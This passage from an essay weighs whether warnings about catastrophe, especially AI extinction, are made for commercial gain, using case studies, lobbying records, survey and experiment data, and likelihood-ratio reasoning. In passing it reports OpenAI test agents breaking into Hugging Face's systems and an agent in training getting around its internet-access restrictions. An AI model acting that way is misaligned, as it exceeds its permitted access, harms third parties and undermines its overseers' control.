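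A fairer test would look at places that did little to prepare. Italy did much less than the United States and also had an uneventful night. If serious faults were widespread, a country that had repaired nothing might have had only a 20% chance of escaping disruption, so its quiet night would be evidence of about 5 to 1 that the warnings were exaggerated. But countries that spent little often ran software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. They may also have relied less on old computers and had time to learn from other people's tests. If these advantages raised their chance of a quiet night to 60%, the evidence falls to less than 2 to 1. These probabilities are invented, but the direction of each adjustment is clear.

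The economist John Quiggin later argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. That seems plausible for an office accounts program but much less so for a power station, and consultants paid by the hour had little reason to distinguish between the two. An opinion column on the technology site ITWeb, which compares the scare with today's warnings about AI, suggests that talk of an apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem look beyond human control. It adds that the problem still took a great deal of repair and testing. Most likely, the hazard was real and some of the spending was necessary and some wasted, but the outcome alone can't show how much was wasted.

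### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared that a new strain of H1N1 influenza had caused a pandemic. Some governments had contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic was declared, and many had stockpiled antiviral drugs, so manufacturers had a lot to gain. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and several governments were left with unwanted vaccine.

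Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, soon argued that drug companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly took up the case, and in 2010 it criticised the World Health Organization for secrecy and for spreading unjustified fear at public expense. In the same month, the BMJ, a medical journal, published an investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It found that scientists who had helped write the organisation's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs, and that the organisation had not published these ties. The organisation was also still withholding the names of the emergency committee members who had advised it on the declaration.

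In 2011, an independent review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the organisation's decisions. But it agreed with some of the criticism, particularly of the secrecy about the emergency committee and the lack of a consistent measure of how severe a pandemic was.

These findings are compatible. The BMJ showed that advisers had undisclosed conflicts of interest, which is a serious fault in itself, but it did not show that the conflicts changed the advice. The review committee looked for signs of influence and found none, though it would have had trouble detecting influence on an adviser who sincerely favored a drug because its maker had been paying him.

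The formal rules explain the declaration without any conspiracy. They depended on how widely a new virus was spreading, and this one had spread to several continents. But to most people, "pandemic" also meant that a great many would die. The World Health Organization's website had carried a description that mentioned enormous numbers of deaths, and the organisation removed it shortly before the declaration, which naturally looked suspicious.

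The outcome was mild mostly because the virus was less severe than feared, not because of prevention. In many countries the vaccine arrived after the main wave of infections had peaked. The early precautions still weren't foolish, because the first reports from Mexico were alarming and officials had to order vaccine months before they could know how deadly the virus would be. If they had correctly put the chance of a severe pandemic at 20%, they would still have ended up with unwanted vaccine four times out of five. The pandemic wasn't harmless, either. Later estimates of the deaths, which included people who had never been tested, were many times higher than the number that laboratories had confirmed.

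### When the interest lay in denial

From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon studied carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and projected how much it would warm the world. For years afterwards, the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the case for global warming was far from airtight. Exxon's profits depended on a product that governments might restrict if they believed the projections.

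In 2015 journalists published internal documents and accused Exxon of misleading the public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the company's old projections with the temperatures that followed, and reported in 2023 that most had been accurate and about as good as those of independent scientists. ITWeb's column cites the difference between such projections and Exxon's public statements to warn against letting an industry define its own risks.

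The company denies misleading anyone. It says its scientists' discussions reflected a debate that was still open, and it did publish some of their research in scientific journals. This defence is partly fair, since a projection made in 1980 was much less certain then than it looks now. The defence is harder to apply to 1997, when nearly twenty more years of research had supported what the company's own scientists had expected.

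The Exxon documents are stronger evidence than most accusers have, because Supran and his colleagues could compare what the company's scientists had written in private with what its managers said in public. Gusterson had to infer what the weapons scientists were thinking from the timing of their interest in asteroids. If someone had found a memo in which Wood admitted that 4-metre asteroids were harmless, the case against him would have rested on the same kind of evidence as the case against Exxon.

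### What the cases can show

Three of the four warnings have had something like a test, and in each case the hazard existed. Large asteroids do cross the Earth's orbit, programs did mishandle the date, and the new virus did spread around the world. But three cases are too few to show that warnings called opportunistic are usually about something real. Even if they had been drawn at random from all such warnings, the method used earlier for years without a nuclear war gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on the share that are about hazards that don't exist, so most of them could be.

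These cases weren't drawn at random, either. People remember them because they were expensive or involved famous scientists. A consultant who invented a hazard and persuaded nobody would be missing from the list, and leaving out such cases makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

Another kind of selection works the other way, because critics tend to ask who profited from a warning after the disaster has failed to arrive. Complaints about the 2009 pandemic grew as its mildness became clear, and hardly anyone would have made them if millions had died. In a hypothetical set of 100 warnings from people with something to gain, 30 come true. If critics accuse 10% of the people who were right and 80% of those who were wrong, they accuse 3 people who were right and 56 who were wrong. Only about 5% of the warnings that drew accusations came true, compared with 30% of all the warnings. Someone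 who studied only the accusations would badly underestimate how often people with something to gain are right.

Prevention is hardest to tell from false alarm in the cases of the year 2000 problem and nuclear winter, where the warning may have changed the outcome. The difficulty hardly arises with large asteroids. Astronomers have watched them without moving any, so the lower estimate can't be the result of a disaster averted. A warning that leads people to measure a hazard can therefore be judged much sooner than one that leads them to prevent it.

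Where the motive seems to have mattered, it affected the details of the warning more than whether the hazard was real. Wood exaggerated the danger from the asteroids that his laboratory's technology was best suited to shooting down. Consultants had reason to treat every program as urgent, and drug companies had reason to favour a response that used drugs. With so few cases, this pattern may be a coincidence. But a reader in 1992 who rightly rejected Wood's figures, and then dismissed the whole subject, would also have ignored the kilometre-sized asteroids, most of which nobody had yet found.

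## Are warnings about AI made for commercial gain?

In the earlier disputes, those who gave warnings often had a remedy to sell, such as a bomb to deflect asteroids or a vaccine against influenza. AI companies' position is stranger because they are warning people about their own product.

The argument became much more prominent in the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose 10% estimate was cited earlier, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent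 AI in line with human values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

Critics answer that such warnings serve the companies whose staff issue them. They make three accusations: that fear helps sell AI, that it leads to rules which hurt rivals, and that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Each accusation implies something about how people will behave, so each can be checked separately.

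### Does fear sell AI?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, made the first accusation at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he thought talk of AI ending the world had been great publicity. He considered it ridiculous for a business to claim that it could wipe out humanity, but thought the claim helped convince investors that its technology was powerful.

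Other critics accept that the warnings may be sincere. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

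If intentions don't matter, the accusation needs evidence that investors or customers respond to the warnings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), claims that investors put in billions more every time somebody says that AI will kill everyone. But AI was also improving quickly over the same years, and investors would have paid for that anyway. The market value of the chipmaker Nvidia rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never once worried about the technology. Nvidia sells chips rather than AI models, so the comparison isn't exact, but investors evidently didn't need to hear about extinction before investing in AI.

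Those figures come from The Obsolete Newsletter, where the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the sales theory in December 2024. If talk of extinction is good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies should be among those who promote it most. Lovely found that only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Sundar Pichai of Google was harder to classify, because he mentioned a possible loss of control in an interview but didn't dwell on it.

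A defender of the theory could reply that a start-up needs fear more than Microsoft does. A company with no profits has to persuade investors that its future earnings will be enormous, and it might do so by saying that its technology could transform or destroy the world. If so, the warnings should be strongest when a company is young and fade as it finds customers. OpenAI's record up to 2024 fits quite well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei also shifted his emphasis, publishing a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how good the future could be.

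Lovely explains the same pattern differently. As the companies grew, they had investors, lawyers and regulators to worry about, which gave them reasons to sound reassuring. If he is right, commercial pressure made the leaders warn less. Both explanations fit the years before 2024, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which is correct.

The warnings returned in 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of those sales. The warnings did coincide with the preparations, but they also coincided with the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, two events whose timing the companies would not have chosen.

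The companies' paid advertisements are better evidence of what they think will appeal to customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Companies that thought customers would find extinction attractive could have put some of it in the adverts. (Investors might still respond differently, since they are buying a share of future profits and don't have to let the product into their homes.)

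The critics also disagree about whether the warnings help AI companies. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, thinks the public is scared to death. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he called the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Ng and LeCun could both be right if fear attracts investors and repels everyone else, but then the net gain to a company is much less obvious than Ng suggests.

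### People with less to sell

If companies invented the danger to sell AI, we would expect people who don't work for them to be less worried. Scott Alexander tested this in an October 2026 Astral Codex Ten post replying to the critics. He cites the AI Impacts survey described earlier, in which over half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. Most respondents were academics, and researchers get no publicity for answering 10% on a survey.

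Alexander concludes that independent experts are just as concerned as company staff. The survey doesn't quite show that, because the comparison would require asking a representative sample of both groups the same question. The best-known estimates from company staff come from people who chose to speak out. Academics also benefit from excitement about AI, which brings them students and grants. But if the warnings were a sales tactic, we would expect most outsiders to be unconcerned, and a great many of them are concerned.

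He also points to Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. Hinton left Google to do this after ten years there, and had presumably already made money from AI. Nobody seems to have shown how either man profits from frightening people on a scale comparable to what he might have earned by staying quiet and joining a company.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

The sales theory also predicts that company leaders discovered the danger at around the time they had something to sell. Alexander collected their earlier statements:

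| | Early warning | First AI company he founded or co-founded |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | October 2013, in a debate about strategy | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Elon Musk | 2014 | OpenAI, December 2015 |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | OpenAI, December 2015 |

The evidence is strongest for Amodei, who didn't work in technology in 2013 and founded Anthropic more than seven years later, so he can't have been advertising a company he had no plan to start. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, to work out how to avoid this. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. A company can therefore include both people who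 fear the technology and people who mainly want to beat the competition, so it is misleading to look for a single motive behind its statements.

Musk had less to gain from warning about AI in 2014 than he has now, although Alexander overstates this by saying he had no business ventures in AI. Musk had already invested in DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought that year, and said he had done so to keep an eye on the technology. In 2015 he promised $10 million for research on AI safety, which he is unlikely to have done for profit.

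Altman is the hardest case. He published his warning ten months before OpenAI was founded, and he may already have been thinking about a company. In the same 2015 post, he wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Alexander quotes the post as proof of sincerity, but a suspicious reader will notice that Altman soon co-founded a lab he could count among the good guys. Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had exploited Musk's fear of AI to get his money and support for OpenAI. A reader who replied to Lovely similarly argued that Altman's record is what one would expect from someone who used the danger to raise funds and then played it down when safety became expensive. Lovely guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015, but accepted that some people had exploited the fear of AI.

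The leaders' statements from 2013 to 2015 are good evidence that they didn't make up the danger after founding their companies. More likely, the people who started AI companies already expected AI to be enormously important, for good or ill. But these early statements can't show how far money has since influenced which of their beliefs the leaders mention and how often.

### What Coxon gave up

Someone raising an alarm for profit would normally avoid losing money by it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, though he had not yet received it. Employees there must stay six months to own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

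If Coxon's shares were to vest evenly over four years, as is common, another two months would have given him an eighth of them, and an opportunist would surely have waited. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though most of it required staying for years in a job he no longer wanted. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would benefit if fear pushed up the value of AI companies in general. But he had accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, which could have lowered the value of those shares.

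Coxon also wrote that the warnings weren't a marketing stunt. In posts translated at length in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said many of his colleagues, including executives and senior researchers, choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but express their fear in private. If so, the companies' public statements understate what their leaders believe. This would be closer to what critics accuse Exxon of doing, which is reassuring the public while worrying in private, than to inventing an alarm for customers.

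Coxon is one witness, and he doesn't describe everyone as equally afraid. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the risk. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he complained that pressure to move quickly could lead it to cut corners. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon's forecast, says that some of Coxon's accusers spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

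Others have left too. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this might cost him about $2 million in equity. He now runs an organisation that forecasts the effects of AI, so concern about AI is still good for his career, but he could have signed and had both a career and the equity. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* reports that Alex Turner resigned in protest from Google's AI division in the summer of 2026.

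Resignations are weak evidence of how common such fears are, because people who stay don't make the news. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Coxon as one of the first employees to leave Anthropic over the risks. Those who stayed may disagree with him, think they can do more good from inside, or want to keep their salaries. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, covers the Palisade Research interviews mentioned earlier. In them, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that their fears were sincere, and that the companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If that is true, employees who want to advance have a reason to keep quiet about the risks.

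### Do the companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Regulation can help a large company if compliance takes a larger share of its smaller rivals' revenue. If a law required a $5 million safety audit, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules in this way to protect themselves.

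Ng thinks the main targets are "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A company that has spent billions on a model doesn't want others to give away a similar one. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes a 2025 dispute that followed Anthropic's report that hackers had used AI to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight. A US senator called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

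LeCun repeated the charge in November 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since 2019 to get governments to ban open models and leave him in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

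The denial doesn't fully answer the charge, because a rule can ban open models without mentioning them. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, withdraw access and change what it does, but can't control a model once it has been openly released. A law that required developers to keep these powers would in effect ban powerful open models. But the difference he described is real, and it would matter to anyone who sincerely feared misuse. His position on open models is therefore what we would expect whether he was sincerely worried or acting out of commercial interest.

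The companies' lobbying is more informative, because the capture theory predicts that those who warn of extinction will also campaign for regulation. OpenAI often opposed it. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, notes that Altman also warned that OpenAI would leave the European Union if the EU's rules became too burdensome. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have burdened those companies and spared most start-ups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

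Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it supported a milder California law, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The exemption for small rivals is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted to crush them, though the duties still apply to large companies that give away their models, such as Meta.

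Political donations are divided in the same way. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Most of this money came from people who wanted less regulation, and Sacks's accusation could apply at most to Anthropic.

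OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position, and both companies supported AI bills in California in 2026. Their support fits almost any theory of their motives, since a company might back regulation because it feared its own technology, expected to influence the details, or preferred a mild law now to a harsh one after the next accident. CBS News reports that Amodei's September 2026 proposals include independent inspectors inside every AI company and safety regulation by Congress. Inspectors would be a burden on Anthropic, but a small competitor would bear a greater burden relative to its size.

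The details of the laws Anthropic supports could help to tell these motives apart. It would be hard to accuse the company of regulatory capture if it supported a rule that exempted small firms, gave developers of open models a workable way to comply and delayed its own next model. The critics would have a strong case if Anthropic opposed every such rule and supported only the ones it already met.

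### Pauses and share offerings

A company that invented a danger for publicity probably wouldn't spend much money avoiding it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It also held back a more powerful model it had planned to release in October.

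If the model would have brought in an extra $4 billion a year, OpenAI loses about $330 million in sales for each month of delay, and perhaps some customers permanently. That would be an expensive way to get publicity. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, because its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a second such attack could bring lawsuits or prosecution. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI was seriously worried about losing control of the AI it already had, but much weaker evidence that its managers expect AI to kill everyone.

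The companies didn't stop competing either. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September, the same month Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, told Reuters that the companies' idea of slowing down was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much each had to wait for the others.

The planned share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic give mixed evidence on whether warnings about AI are made for commercial gain. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that Altman called an OpenAI offering in 2026 inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Analysts had expected the offering to value the company at over $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. If fear made investors keener, that concern should have been a reason to go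 ahead, though Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have been planning a delay anyway. Anthropic continued with its own offering, which might raise up to $100 billion.

Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American disclosure rules require companies to describe the main risks of an investment. A company that leaves one out may face lawsuits from shareholders, while listing an unlikely risk does it little harm. Once Amodei and Hubinger had said in public that AI might destroy humanity, the lawyers would have found it hard to leave the subject out, whatever anyone at the company believed. The warning is therefore probably neither strong evidence of sincerity nor a boast.

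Money most plausibly matters in the step from recognizing the danger to deciding what the companies should do about it. In Seymour's account, "the risk is the justification", because if careful people don't build the technology, reckless people will. Coxon similarly says that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe they have to build it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Seymour treats this reasoning as an excuse, while Coxon treats it as a sincere but arrogant gamble. Either way, the belief is very convenient for someone whose salary and shares depend on continuing the work. A person can be right that AI is dangerous and still be too easily persuaded that their own company should be the one to build it.

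### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, republished a passage with two objections. First, portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while others are left out.

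*Nature*'s first objection seems to conflict with Ng's, which is that the warnings lead to too much regulation. Both could be right if politicians passed laws about future superintelligence and open models but did nothing about biased software or lost jobs.

Calo suggests that a company might like that outcome because correcting today's errors and biases would take staff and money, whereas "mitigating the risk of extinction" might require only some vague reports, a few workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. This suspicion was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to apply to an effort to slow down AI itself, which would cost the companies far more. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Internazionale's *Il panico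 fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's longer list of harms, which includes employers who use the threat of automation to hold down wages, data centres that consume water and energy, and fraud that exploits poorly protected systems.

Price quotes the *Nature* editorial, which contrasts "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks with serious discussion of "actual risks". This contrast assumes that existential risks aren't actual risks, which is the point in dispute. If AI has a real chance of killing everyone, that is an actual risk, even though it hasn't happened yet. The editorial could still be right about how these narratives affect public attention, and that can be tested.

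Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

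Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give immediate harms lower ratings. These are the changes in the ratings of immediate harms:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
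| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction theory predicts, although only the first is clearly more than chance.

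The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact. It narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment, and the larger third experiment found a slight rise. The P-value published for that rise implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 in the third experiment is unlikely. The gap between the two experiments is wider than chance usually produces. It isn't clear why, though the second experiment differed by including British participants and having each person rate one statement per category instead of all of them.

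The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Even so, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

These results count against the simplest version of the charge, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and jobs. But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines rather than to years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems.

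Government actions in 2023 are also mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy and fairness. Charitable funding for work on present harms doesn't seem to have disappeared. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, nearly four times as much per year as in its 2021 grant. That is only one recipient, but if work on present harms and work on catastrophe were simply competing for funds, we would expect its funding to have fallen.

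Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, have a more practical worry. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they're right, people who want AI regulated might be wasting their efforts by talking about extinction. But they wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 100 million views, so they may have underestimated how much attention the subject could attract, though it's unclear whether that attention will last.

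*Nature*'s objection about who gets to speak has held up better. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists assume the builders of AI must know best and include critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, if at all, as token sceptics. The experiments didn't test this. A public debate about whether AI could kill everyone needs people who understand epidemics, power grids and war, and knowing how to train AI models doesn't give someone that expertise.

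### Interests on the other side

Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used to train AI, told a conference in Berlin in October 2026 that warnings of extinction were "cheap" and "made up". In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner, hoping he would tone down his warnings. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive for silence. Amodei now says that the industry "lied to people" for too long about whether the technology had risks.

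LeCun also has a commercial interest. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Bezos. The company is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which he considers a slow route to human-level intelligence. If those models were close to superintelligence, investors would have less reason to fund his alternative.

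But LeCun was already on Zuckerberg's side of the argument in 2014, more than ten years before he had the start-up. He passes the test Alexander applies to Amodei, though he was working for Facebook at the time. Both men probably believe what they say, but they contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. We can't find out which by looking further into their finances.

### Critics who dispute the evidence

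Some critics think that the warnings are mistaken and can explain why without discussing anyone's motives. Marcus accepts that people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe what they say, and calls Coxon's account useful evidence of how they think. His objection is that nobody has shown convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing every one of them. He adds that people who train AI models have no special knowledge of war. (He does also think that the warnings have made the companies richer, but his argument about extinction would work just as well if they hadn't.)

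The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports a similar argument from Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND. He considers forecasts of extinction to be prophecies, because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues couldn't rule out extinction by nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, but concluded that whoever attempted it would have to overcome serious obstacles.

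Seymour also argues that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does, and that the agents at Hugging Face did what their designers had set them up to do. LeCun agrees that the agents were following instructions, and blames badly designed barriers. They may be right about what happened inside the models, but this is less reassuring than they suggest, because a system without desires can still cause harm that its makers failed to foresee. OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI didn't want them to.

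Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* scorns the probabilities that AI researchers exchange, but also criticises people on the left who reflexively answered Coxon by saying that the companies were just trying to scare everyone. That response fits their existing suspicions too easily. An opponent could answer Marcus by describing a detailed route to extinction and asking experts on disease or war to find the flaw. It is much harder to answer someone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch, because a marketer would also have written, as Coxon did, that they weren't a marketing stunt.

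## Does a speaker's motive bear on whether the warning is true?

A speaker's motive is relevant to judging whether a warning is true, but it does not refute the warning. People who defend a warning often say that the motive is irrelevant, while critics often treat it as a refutation.

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief purely by where it came from. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who rejects a senator's reasons because she got the idea from a dream. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking with cancer, and that the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against smoking bans. The argument failed because overwhelming evidence from other sources showed that smoking is harmful.

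A bad motive can't refute a claim. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only to keep her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would losing donations over it make it right.

But motives are still relevant, as Boudry shows with Ouija boards. People at a séance rest their hands on a cup, which then spells out messages, and some of them conclude that a ghost is moving it. Psychologists have found that these people push the cup themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. This takes away the reason they had for believing in ghosts, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

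Most of us can't check a climate model or an argument about superintelligence ourselves, so much of our evidence about global catastrophes is that somebody who seems to know the subject has warned us. If that person would have given the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence.

### A warning as evidence

A listener can treat a warning like any other observation, by asking how probable it would be if the danger were real and how probable if it weren't:

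odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning given danger) / P(warning given no danger)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above one raises belief, a ratio of one leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below one lowers it (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009, *Argument Content and Argument Source*).

Suppose the listener's other evidence gives the danger a probability of 1%, and the speaker would be 90% likely to warn if it were real. The effect of the warning then depends on how likely she would be to warn if it weren't:

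| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

The first row comes from 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%. In the last row, the speaker's motive is so strong that she is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, so her warning doesn't change the probability that it is.

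A listener who thought the speaker was disinterested, and then learned of such a motive, should lower their estimate from 15% back to 1%. This only removes what the warning had added, though it may feel as if the motive were evidence against the danger. If the other evidence had supported 20%, the estimate should return to 20%.

The table also shows that, to give a warning no weight as evidence, a critic has to establish that the speaker would have been just as likely to issue it if there were no danger. Almost everyone who issues a warning gains something from it, if only attention. Many people with a motive to exaggerate also have a conscience, a reputation and colleagues who would contradict them, so they probably belong somewhere in the middle rows.

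### When a warning should lower belief

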